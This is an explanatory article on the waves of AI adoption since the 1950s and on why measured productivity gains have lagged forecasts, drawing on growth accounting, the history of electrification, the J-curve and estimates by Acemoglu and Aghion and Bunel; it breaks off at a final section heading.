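# Waves of AI adoption since the 1950s and the gap between expected and measured productivity gains

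## The waves of AI and how productivity is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as translating a document or diagnosing a fault. Businesses and governments have adopted it in several waves since the 1950s. Each wave is a period in which one family of AI methods attracts rising investment and gains users. Forecasters predicted large economic gains in each wave, but productivity statistics, which compare what an economy produces with the labour and other resources it uses, later showed much smaller gains, or none that anyone could confidently trace to AI. Economists disagree about why, and their explanations depend on when each wave came and on what the statistics include and leave out.

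### Four waves and two winters

AI became a research field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) traces the booms and busts that followed, and the dates below largely follow that paper. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest after a wave disappoints.

| Years | Wave or winter | What the method does, or why funding fell |
|---|---|---|
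| 1950s and 1960s | Symbolic programs and machine translation | Programs manipulate symbols, including words, by explicit rules |
| Mid-1970s to 1980 | First AI winter | Programs built on logic fail to cope with real-world problems |
| 1980s | Expert systems | Programs apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists |
| Late 1980s to mid-1990s | Second AI winter | Expert systems prove brittle and expensive to maintain |
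| 2010s | Machine learning | Programs find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules |
| Since late 2022 | Generative AI | Machine-learning models produce text, code, images or actions |

Two official reports led up to the first AI winter. A US committee, ALPAC, judged machine translation a failure in 1966, and the Lighthill report on AI research followed in Britain in 1973. Expert systems had different problems. Their rules gave good answers within a narrow subject but became unreliable at its edges, and writing and updating them was a continuing expense.

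These dates simplify the history, because AI remained in use between the mid-1990s and 2012, when a breakthrough in computer vision set off the machine-learning wave. Google and Amazon used search and recommendation techniques that came out of AI research, and specialised programs for fraud detection and telephone networks appeared, some under the newer name of data mining. Expert systems continued to be used inside other products. Oracle, for example, added rule processing to its database software. Economic historians probably attribute some of AI's contribution in those years to "computers" or "software".

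The waves also differ enormously in size. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reports that investment in private companies focused on AI rose from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. These figures cover different kinds of investment and are not adjusted for inflation, so they are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

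### Output per hour and what lies behind it

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, and measuring both output and hours requires decisions about what to count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics includes coffee breaks, machine downtime and paid travel between job sites in hours worked, but excludes paid holidays, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods. An employee who uses an AI tool to finish a report an hour early, then sits idle for that hour, adds nothing to measured productivity.

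Output in the headline US productivity series means business output, excluding farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households. This covers about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's total output, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If AI helps a teacher in a state school or a patient reading about her illness at home, the series does not count the gain.

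Another limitation of labour productivity as a measure of technological progress is that it rises both when a firm invents a better way of working and when it buys each worker more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to separate the two. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital.

The method, growth accounting, goes back to a 1957 article by the economist Robert Solow (the same Solow who complained thirty years later that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics). It starts from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a multiplier A that stands for technology. In growth rates this becomes:

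ΔA/A ≈ ΔQ/Q − s × ΔK/K − (1 − s) × ΔL/L

Here ΔQ/Q is the growth rate of output, the other fractions are the growth rates of technology, capital and labour, and s is capital's share of total costs. TFP growth is therefore output growth minus a weighted average of the growth in the two inputs. The weights rest on two assumptions, perfect competition and constant returns to scale. Under perfect competition, each input is paid what it adds to output, so its share of total costs can serve as its weight. Constant returns to scale means that doubling both inputs doubles output, which makes the weights sum to one.

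In the United States in 2025, output of private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6 percent, capital input by 2.7 percent and labour input (hours, adjusted for the skills and experience of the workforce) by 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). A capital share of about 0.38 fits the agency's totals. Capital then contributed 0.38 × 2.7, or about 1.0 percentage point, and labour 0.62 × 1.1, or about 0.7. Subtracting both from 2.6 leaves total factor productivity growth of 0.9 percent. The agency, which works from unrounded numbers, publishes 0.8 percent.

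In the same data, hours worked rose by only 0.4 percent that year, so labour productivity (output per hour) rose by 2.2 percent. Extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points of that gain, a more skilled and experienced workforce 0.4, and TFP 0.8, a little over a third of the total. The remaining 0.1 is rounding error.

This matters for AI because data centres and software are capital, so a boom in building and buying them can push labour productivity well ahead of TFP before anyone has found a better way to work. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) documents such a divergence from about mid-1996, early in the internet boom, and another in recent years.

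TFP also reflects more than technology. Because it is a remainder, it includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, as well as any error in measuring the inputs. Neither statistic measures AI's contribution separately.

### The waves beside the productivity record

Short-run productivity figures are too erratic to be very useful, so economists compare averages over many years. In the US business sector, for example, annualised growth in output per hour rose from minus 1.0 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.2 percent in the third.

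| Period | US labour productivity growth per year | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | Symbolic programs and machine translation |
| 1973–1995 | 1.2% to 1.5%, depending on the sub-period | First winter, expert systems, second winter |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | No wave |
| 2005–2019 | 1.3% (2005–2016); 1.5% (2007–2019) | Machine learning, from about 2012 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | Generative AI, from late 2022 |

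The figures up to 1995 come from an older tabulation by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, those for 1995–2004 and 2005–2016 from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the rest from the bureau's 2026 releases. Other series give somewhat different growth rates. Equitable Growth's *The pace of productivity growth and misallocation in the United States* reproduces data from the economist John Fernald that show 3.3 percent a year for 1948–1973 and 1.48 percent for 1973–1995. The averages also change with revisions. The bureau's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019* gave 1.4 percent for 2007–2019, and the figure is now 1.5 percent. A difference of a tenth of a point therefore means little, but the difference between the fast and slow periods is large. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at 2.8 percent a year and in about 50 years at 1.4 percent.

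The waves of AI do not line up well with the periods of fast productivity growth. The first wave coincided with rapid growth, but AI was then mostly confined to laboratories and their government sponsors, and Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says radical new technologies did not drive the postwar boom. Expert systems arrived in the middle of a twenty-year slowdown, with output per hour growing by 1.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1990. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out that the personal computer also rose during that slowdown.

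Productivity grew quickly in the decade after 1995, when there was no AI wave, and economists usually credit computers and the internet. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, even Robert Gordon, who regards the decade as a temporary break in a long decline, accepts that information technology drove the growth. Growth accounting supports this view. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, capital input from computers grew by 28.6 percent a year in 1990–2000, against 5.8 percent in 2007–2019. Computers and other information-processing equipment added 0.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the 1990s and only 0.2 points in the later period.

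Machine learning then took off during another period of slow productivity growth in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth had also fallen after the mid-2000s in 28 of 29 other countries. Growth has been faster since late 2019, but Syverson (2026), one of Brynjolfsson's two coauthors, thinks it is too early to say whether AI is responsible.

Five periods in one country are weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity, because much else changed between them. The expert-system wave was also almost certainly too small to show up in national figures. US output in 1985 was a little over $4 trillion. Even if American firms had made all of that year's $1 billion investment, it would have equaled about one dollar in every four thousand of output. To raise growth by a tenth of a percentage point, the systems would have had to yield over $4 billion in extra output, four times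 the amount invested. The record is evidence against any claim that an AI wave before 2020 set off a national boom, but it is consistent with many smaller gains.

### Hype, and three places where a forecast can fail

Hype is more usefully defined as expectations stronger than the evidence of the time supported than as any excitement the speaker thinks is overdone, which is its ordinary meaning. It can be detected by comparing dated forecasts with what happened. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that "within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, around the second AI winter, and fifty years after the forecast Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged the field to be well behind it. Eric Schmidt, then of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the world was entering an "age of abundance",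 but his remark can't be tested this way because it gives no date or quantity.

One missed forecast does not prove hype, because a sensible forecast can fail through bad luck. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence. The same test has to apply to pessimistic forecasts. In 2016, the US Congressional Budget Office's ten-year forecast was for labour productivity to grow 1.8 percent a year, and in 2017 the office cut that to 1.5 percent. Growth since late 2019 has run above both numbers, although the ten years are not quite over and the office's measure may not match the headline series exactly.

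Forecasts of economic gain from AI can go wrong at three points. First, the technology may turn out less capable than its promoters promised. Minsky's forecast failed this way, and so did expert systems in cases their rules did not cover.

Another possible explanation is that the technology works but few people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which a neural network, a type of machine-learning program, matched 21 dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer. The test didn't measure how many clinics went on to use such a program. Surveys of use also need careful interpretation. The adoption rate is the share of firms or people who use AI at all, while intensity of use is the share of working time or tasks in which they use it. Syverson compares industries by the share of companies, weighted by employment, that have adopted AI, which is highest in information, finance and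 professional services. By that kind of measure, a company where a few clerks occasionally draft letters with a chatbot can count the same as an equally large one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

Finally, measured productivity may barely move even when people use a capable technology. Senator's example is the medical expert system, which did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of their job. If diagnosis takes up a tenth of the working day, a program that halves that time frees 5 percent of the day, and output per hour rises only if the doctor uses the freed time to see more patients. Mary Daly, in a letter for the San Francisco Fed (2026), judges that applied machine learning before the current wave similarly demonstrated AI's value without producing sustained gains in productivity growth. A technology can therefore work, and score highly on tests, even if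 productivity statistics stay flat and no one has gained from it.

### Four explanations

At a conference in 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed four possible explanations for why high hopes for AI coexisted with weak productivity statistics: false hopes, mismeasurement, redistribution (a few firms capture the gains, and competition for them wastes resources) and delays in putting the technology to use. Three of the four explanations now debated draw on that list.

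- The gains are real but come late, because firms must first reorganise their work around the technology.
- The gains are small, because AI improves only a limited part of what an economy does.
- The gains already exist, but the statistics fail to record them or rivalry between firms cancels them out.
- Generative AI, which spreads over computers and networks that people already have, will pay off faster than earlier technologies did.

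## The view that gains come late

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for expecting a new technology to take a long time to raise productivity. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) he compared the computer, which had so far done little for measured productivity, with the dynamo, an early electric generator. American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity surged only in the 1920s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to AI. In 2017 they listed four explanations for the gap between expected and measured productivity gains, and thought delay had probably contributed most.

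### The argument

The first premise of Brynjolfsson and colleagues is that AI is a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these criteria in the 1990s. The steam engine meets them easily. It was first used mainly to pump water out of coal mines, and later made railways possible, which needed standard time to keep their schedules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that machine learning is a good candidate too. Many jobs involve some kind of prediction, such as what is causing an illness or which way to turn a steering wheel. The programs improve as data accumulate. Better machine vision also helps make other inventions practical, such as driverless cars, as errors in spotting pedestrians fell from one in 30 video frames to about one in 30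 million.

This claim is about machine learning. Expert systems fit the definition badly because they covered narrow subjects and used hand-written rules. Explaining the disappointments of the 1980s as delayed gains therefore requires treating all AI since the 1950s as a single technology.

The second premise is that users get most of such a technology's benefit only after making other changes. A company that adopts AI may need to collect data, retrain staff, redesign its procedures and sometimes find new suppliers. When firms install enterprise-planning software, which coordinates work across a company, they almost always spend several times more on redesign and training than on the hardware and software. Online shopping needed even wider changes. Retailers first had to build a new distribution network, and customers had to change their habits. Online shopping made up 0.2 percent of US retail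 sales in 1999, when excitement about it peaked, and took almost two more decades to approach 10 percent.

Third, this complementary investment is slow and mostly uncounted. It is slow partly because established firms are so good at the old way of working that they fail to see the new one, and because many attempts at large-scale change fail. Accountants record a server as an asset, but if ten employees spend six months redesigning how a company handles insurance claims, their wages usually appear only as a cost. National statistics similarly include the hours those employees worked but not the improved procedure they produced.

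Weak productivity figures are therefore to be expected in the early years of a technology, whether or not it later produces large gains. The argument is useful for showing that optimism about AI can be justified despite poor statistics, but it does not show that large gains are likely. The case for expecting them has to come from the historical record and from estimates of the uncounted investment.

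### How factories electrified

In the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel powered the typical American factory. It turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected this shaft to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, that a breakdown could stop the entire factory, and that turning the shafts alone took between one-third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

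Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. They began by replacing the steam engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, which used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept running, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a 25 percent saving cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

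Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, removed the shafts. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, and it usually cost more to install. But it let managers arrange machines in the order in which work passed through them, and the clear ceiling left room for overhead cranes and better lighting. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had raised output by 20 or 30 percent, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These reports came from enthusiasts and may not have been typical, but the gains they described were far larger than any possible saving on coal.

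The figures below, from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, show electric motors' share of the total power capacity that drove factory machinery.

| Year | Electric share | Typical use of electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | A motor in place of the steam engine |
| 1899 | 5% | The same, with group drive spreading |
| 1909 | 25% | Mainly group drive |
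| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Mainly unit drive |

Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive by about 1901, but it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. One reason was that toolmakers still built most machines to run from belts. Cheap electricity from power companies also became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because it was unprofitable to replace old factories that still worked.

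Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than to separate inventions in a few industries. Factories also needed less capital for each unit of output, especially in the industries where electrification had gone furthest.

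David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws then kept it low. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer, which suited electrified plants, where one careless worker could disrupt the whole line.

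British factories electrified quickly between the wars and had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, but TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before 1913 to 1.9 percent in 1924–1937. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience coping with high wages and that American high schools produced more workers who could easily learn new routines. This fits the theory that the payoff depends on complements. It also means that nobody could have predicted the size of the American surge from the technology alone.

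### The Solow paradox and the computer boom

Solow's 1987 complaint that computers were missing from the productivity statistics became known as the Solow paradox. Part of the explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy's equipment. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they reached their long-run level of about 5 percent of business equipment only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, and the share had been half that ten years earlier. David and Wright judge that computers had spread about as far through American business by the late 1980s as electrification had through American factories at the start of the century.

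How offices used the machines is another part of the answer. During the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers replaced single-task machines such as dedicated word processors. They made documents look better and let managers produce more reports, but David and Wright argue that they did little to change how people worked together. Large companies often used them as terminals for an older central computer, much as factories had fitted electric motors to their old line shafts.

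The best evidence of delay comes from individual companies. In 2003 Brynjolfsson and the economist Lorin Hitt found that firms' investments in information technology were associated with small productivity gains over one year and larger gains over longer periods, with a peak after about seven years. Well-managed firms may buy more computers and also become more productive for other reasons, so the study does not prove that computers caused the gains. But the pattern is what one would expect if firms needed years to reorganise.

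The paradox seemed to resolve when US productivity growth picked up after 1995. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that annual productivity growth was about one percentage point higher in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. They attributed almost half of the increase to businesses' growing use of information technology and about another quarter to more efficient production of computers and computer chips.

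These estimates are good evidence that computers eventually raised productivity, but weaker evidence that reorganisation was the reason. Most of the increase that Oliner and Sichel attribute to computers came from firms buying more of them as prices fell, and from progress within the computer industry. Any late returns from redesigned work would be mainly in the remainder, mixed with everything else that affects TFP. But firms might not have bought so many computers in the late 1990s if they hadn't spent the previous decade learning how to use them.

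### The productivity J-curve

A delay in the gains would by itself leave productivity growth flat. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measured growth can look worse than flat while firms are preparing and can overstate actual growth afterwards.

Their argument extends the growth accounting that Solow developed. Let Y be the output that statisticians count, and let I be new intangible capital, which they don't count, with price z. The economy really produces Y + zI. It does so with ordinary capital K, labour L and the stock of intangible capital U that firms have already built:

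Y + zI = A × f(K, U, L)

Standard growth accounting omits I from the left side and U from the right. These omissions have opposite effects. Leaving out some output makes productivity growth look too low when that output is rising, while leaving out an input makes it look too high when that input is growing. If g stands for a growth rate and r for the yearly cost of using a unit of intangible capital, then:

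measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rU/Y) × g(U) − (zI/Y) × g(I)

When a new technology arrives, firms have little intangible capital related to it, but their investment in that capital is rising quickly. The effect of the new investment is larger than that of the existing stock, so measured productivity growth is too low. Years later, the stock is large and new investment has levelled off. The effect of the stock is then larger, and measured growth is too high. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

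Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a lecture based on the joint work, gives a simpler version. It assumes that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital, and that statisticians credit ordinary capital with all income that does not go to labour. If η is uncounted investment as a share of total output, then:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g(I) − g(K))

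Suppose measured TFP grows by 0.8 percent a year, uncounted investment is 5 percent of total output, and ordinary capital grows by 3 percent a year. If uncounted investment grows by 20 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (20 − 3), or about 1.6 percent, twice the measured rate. If uncounted investment then stops growing, true TFP growth falls to about 0.6 percent.

Uncounted investment therefore distorts the figures substantially only if it is large and grows at a different rate from other capital. Syverson estimates, for example, that each dollar of research and development goes with perhaps another dollar of intangible capital, but the resulting error in TFP is small because research spending has been a stable share of investment for decades.

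Suppose a company uses 100 units of labour and equipment each year and normally produces output worth 100. In the second year, it diverts 5 percent of its effort from serving customers to redesigning its procedures around AI. In the third year, the new procedures raise its output by 8. For simplicity, assume the procedures cost 5 to develop and become obsolete after one year of use, and ignore interest.

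| Year | Counted output | Uncounted investment | Intangible capital used up | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 108 | 0 | 5 | 108 | 102.9 |

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), with the first year set to 100. In the second year the company produces goods worth 95 and procedures worth 5, so its true productivity is unchanged, but measured productivity falls by 5 percent because the procedures aren't counted. In the third year it produces 108 from inputs of 105, which include the 5 in procedures, so true productivity is 108/105, or about 102.9 percent of its original level. A statistician who counts only the 100 units of labour and equipment reports 108, a rise of almost 14 percent in a year, although the true increase was about 3 percent.

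For labour productivity, the dip in the second year is still an error, but the rise in the third is real, because output per hour does not subtract the contribution of any capital.

Investment in driverless cars is a real example of the dip. Companies invested about $80 billion in them between 2014 and 2017, which led to almost no sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if all of this money had gone to labour, it would have lowered measured US labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

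### Estimates for software and AI

Nobody observes uncounted investment directly, so the researchers infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at $10 more for each extra dollar of computers and software it owns, the other $9 may represent the training and procedures that make the computers useful. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang estimated the increase in company value at about $12, with a standard error of $4. Syverson and his coauthors used $10 and tried values as low as $2.

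After adjusting for intangible capital related to software and hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. Software accounts for most of the difference. According to Syverson, software-related intangibles put true TFP 12.4 percent above the measured level in 2016, compared with 3.7 percent for hardware. He says the early period of understatement is over for hardware, where official figures have lately overstated growth, but he is less sure about software.

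These are large numbers, but they accumulated over decades. They also depend on treating share prices as evidence of useful intangible capital. A company's shares may instead be expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic.

The estimates for AI are smaller and rougher. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that uncounted AI-related investment may have amounted to 0.55 percent of US output in 2017. For Australia, Syverson took a forecast of $1.9 billion in AI investment in 2022 and assumed each dollar went with about $5 of intangible investment, which gives $9.5 billion of missing output, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. The same forecast had AI investment growing 24 percent a year. If the uncounted part grew equally fast and ordinary capital grew by 3 percent, Syverson's formula implies that official figures understated TFP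 growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point. He also thought AI investment before 2020 was probably too small to have affected national figures.

The J-curve therefore cannot explain why productivity growth was so weak after 2004, when machine learning was emerging. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, calculate that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. Correcting for uncounted investment adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth between the end of 2004 and the end of 2017. Syverson finds that the correction makes the slowdown larger, because it adds more to growth in the preceding boom. Unmeasured gains are not a credible explanation for those years, so anyone who explains them by delay has to argue that the gains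 had not yet arrived.

### A short boom and a long wait

Computers took about 25 years to affect the productivity statistics, and the boom that followed lasted only about ten. Gordon regards it as a one-off, and Krugman argues that its "disappointingly early petering out" deserves as much weight as the precedent of electrification. This is a serious problem for the hope that a long wait for AI will end in a long period of fast growth. Electrification was followed by a longer period of high growth, which David and Wright see as starting in the 1920s and lasting into the 1970s.

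A decade of growth at 2.8 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent leaves output per hour about 15 percent higher, and the gain remains after growth slows again. A permanent increase in the growth rate would be worth much more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gains from a general purpose technology can come in more than one wave. In the era of electric motors and the internal combustion engine, US labour productivity growth accelerated from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932 and then averaged 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. AI might similarly bring a second wave of gains from information technology. They also show that productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next. The earlier decade explains less than 1 percent of the variation in labour productivity growth.

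The first point rests on one episode, and the growth of the 1930s came during the recovery from the Great Depression. It shows that a second wave is possible but is little evidence of how likely one is. The second point is a good answer to pessimists who simply extend the recent trend, but it gives no reason to expect a boom.

The other main objection is that nobody knows how long the lag should be. Chicago Booth puts it at nearly 50 years for steam in the United States and about 25 for the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. By those precedents, the payoff would come between 2037 and 2062 if the count starts in 2012, when the machine-learning wave began, but it is already late if the count starts in 1956. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that governments can shorten the delay, for example by investing in education and removing barriers to reorganisation, which is sensible but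 makes the date even harder to predict. The precedents are also all technologies that succeeded, so they may overstate the case for waiting.

David and Wright think the history of electrification justified saying, around 2000, that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but they deny it showed that a productivity surge must follow. They also worry that economists apply the term "general purpose technology" too freely, since published lists have come to include lasers and the factory system. If the label is doubtful for some of those, calling AI a general purpose technology does not settle how much it will add to productivity.

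The view makes some predictions that could be proved wrong before 2037. If the delay comes from reorganisation, firms that adopt AI, retrain their staff and redesign their work should become more productive than similar firms within several years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's result for computers suggests this would take about seven years. If well-matched comparisons showed no advantage by then, they would cast serious doubt on the analogy with computers. Studies of firms that adopted machine learning in the 2010s already provide a partial test.

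National figures could eventually provide evidence against this view too. Uncounted investment in AI cannot keep growing faster than other capital forever. Once its growth slows to the same rate, Syverson's formula implies that measured TFP growth should be slightly higher than true growth. If measured growth were still weak then, and gains had not spread across industries the way they did in the 1920s, mismeasured investment could no longer explain the weakness. Defenders of the view could still say that the real gains needed more time, but they would have to explain what firms had yet to build.

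## The view that the gains are small

Economists who expect small gains from AI usually accept that it is useful for many tasks, but they doubt that the savings will add up to a boom, because those tasks make up only a small part of the economy's costs.

### Hulten's theorem

Their usual starting point is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, when some activity becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly that activity's share of total costs multiplied by the saving:

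TFP gain ≈ share of costs affected × proportional saving on them

If road haulage accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs and better lorries make it 10 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5 percent. The freed labour and equipment can then raise output by about 0.5 percent.

The formula leaves out any further gain from moving workers and equipment to new uses. In an efficient economy that gain is negligible for small changes, because firms already use their resources where they earn the most. A large saving in a minor activity can therefore add less to productivity than a small saving in a major one. For example, an 80 percent saving on 1 percent of costs adds 0.8 percent, while a 2 percent saving on half of all costs adds 1 percent.

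### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known application to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel memorial prize, multiplies four numbers to estimate AI's effect on US productivity over ten years.

Drawing on a 2023 study of language models by Eloundou and colleagues, Acemoglu estimates that AI could make 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks substantially faster. In a study of computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms would profit from using it for only 23 percent of suitable tasks at current costs, and Acemoglu applies that percentage to AI in general. He therefore estimates that AI will affect about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks (0.199 × 0.23) within ten years.

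For the saving on each task he uses 27 percent, the average from a trial with customer-service workers (14 percent) and one with professionals doing writing tasks (40 percent). This is a saving on labour only. Tasks also need equipment and buildings, so he multiplies by labour's share of the costs, which is 57 percent. The result is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

AI therefore raises TFP by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of such estimates, lists a labour share of 53.5 percent, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.66 percent. Nobody could detect a gain of this size in national statistics, since ordinary revisions to annual growth rates can be larger.

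Acemoglu thinks even this figure may be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his estimate was roughly 0.55 percent in June 2026, so two years of better models had not changed his mind.

Better models would change the estimate only modestly if they did the same tasks. Labour on the affected tasks accounts for about 2.6 percent (4.6 percent × 0.57) of the economy's total costs. If AI did all of that work perfectly and at no cost, and the economy kept the same mix of tasks, the gain would still be under 3 percent. A much larger effect would require AI to take on many more tasks.

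### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs and got a productivity gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, or 6.8 percent over the decade. The last column below recalculates Acemoglu's estimate with only one of his inputs replaced by theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
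|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those that are profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **Ten-year TFP gain, all inputs** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | |

Aghion and Bunel's change to the share of exposed tasks matters most, since it alone triples Acemoglu's estimate, but it is also the least well supported of their changes. Their figure of 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than at individual tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues looked at tasks and found 18.5 percent in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. A lawyer's job may require many abilities that AI has but also include court appearances and client meetings that AI does little to shorten. Sixty percent is therefore probably too high for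 a formula that needs the share of tasks.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu bases his profitable share of 23 percent on costs at the time of the computer-vision study, and he holds that share constant for ten years. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, the study's projections put the profitable share at around 50 percent after a decade, and if costs halved every year it would reach about 80 percent.

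The difference in savings is smaller and comes mostly from the choice of trials. Aghion and Bunel include a trial with programmers, which Acemoglu excludes because it tested a very narrow task. They also use the larger gains that customer-service workers achieved after a few months.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by taking the lowest and highest plausible value of every input. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* also models likely adoption rates and the links between industries, and its main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 points. Forecasters tend to be more optimistic than Acemoglu too. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0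 percent in typical medium-run forecasts.

### Gordon and the narrow reach of digital technology

Robert Gordon reached a similar view from economic history before generative AI. In an IMF article (2016), he argued that advances since 1970 had mostly been in entertainment, communication and information processing, while progress had slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions, which together matter more to most people. In Hulten's terms, digital technology brought large savings on a small share of costs.

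According to Gordon's figures, reported in MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact*, US TFP grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994 and 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004. If computers and the internet caused all of the increase after 1994, they added 0.46 percentage points a year for a decade. Aghion and Bunel's estimate for AI is about one and a half times as large, and Acemoglu's is about a seventh as large.

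The argument applies less neatly to AI. Gordon was mainly describing what people consume, but AI lowers the cost of producing things, and even builders and hospitals employ people to write, plan and keep records. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) classify 62.4 percent of US workers as having cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. But they estimate that AI affected only 14 percent of the economy's tasks by mid-2026, a figure they base on how people use one AI assistant, Claude, and consider conservative. AI could therefore affect much more of the economy than Gordon's argument implies, although it had not done so by mid-2026.

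### Frey's verification tax

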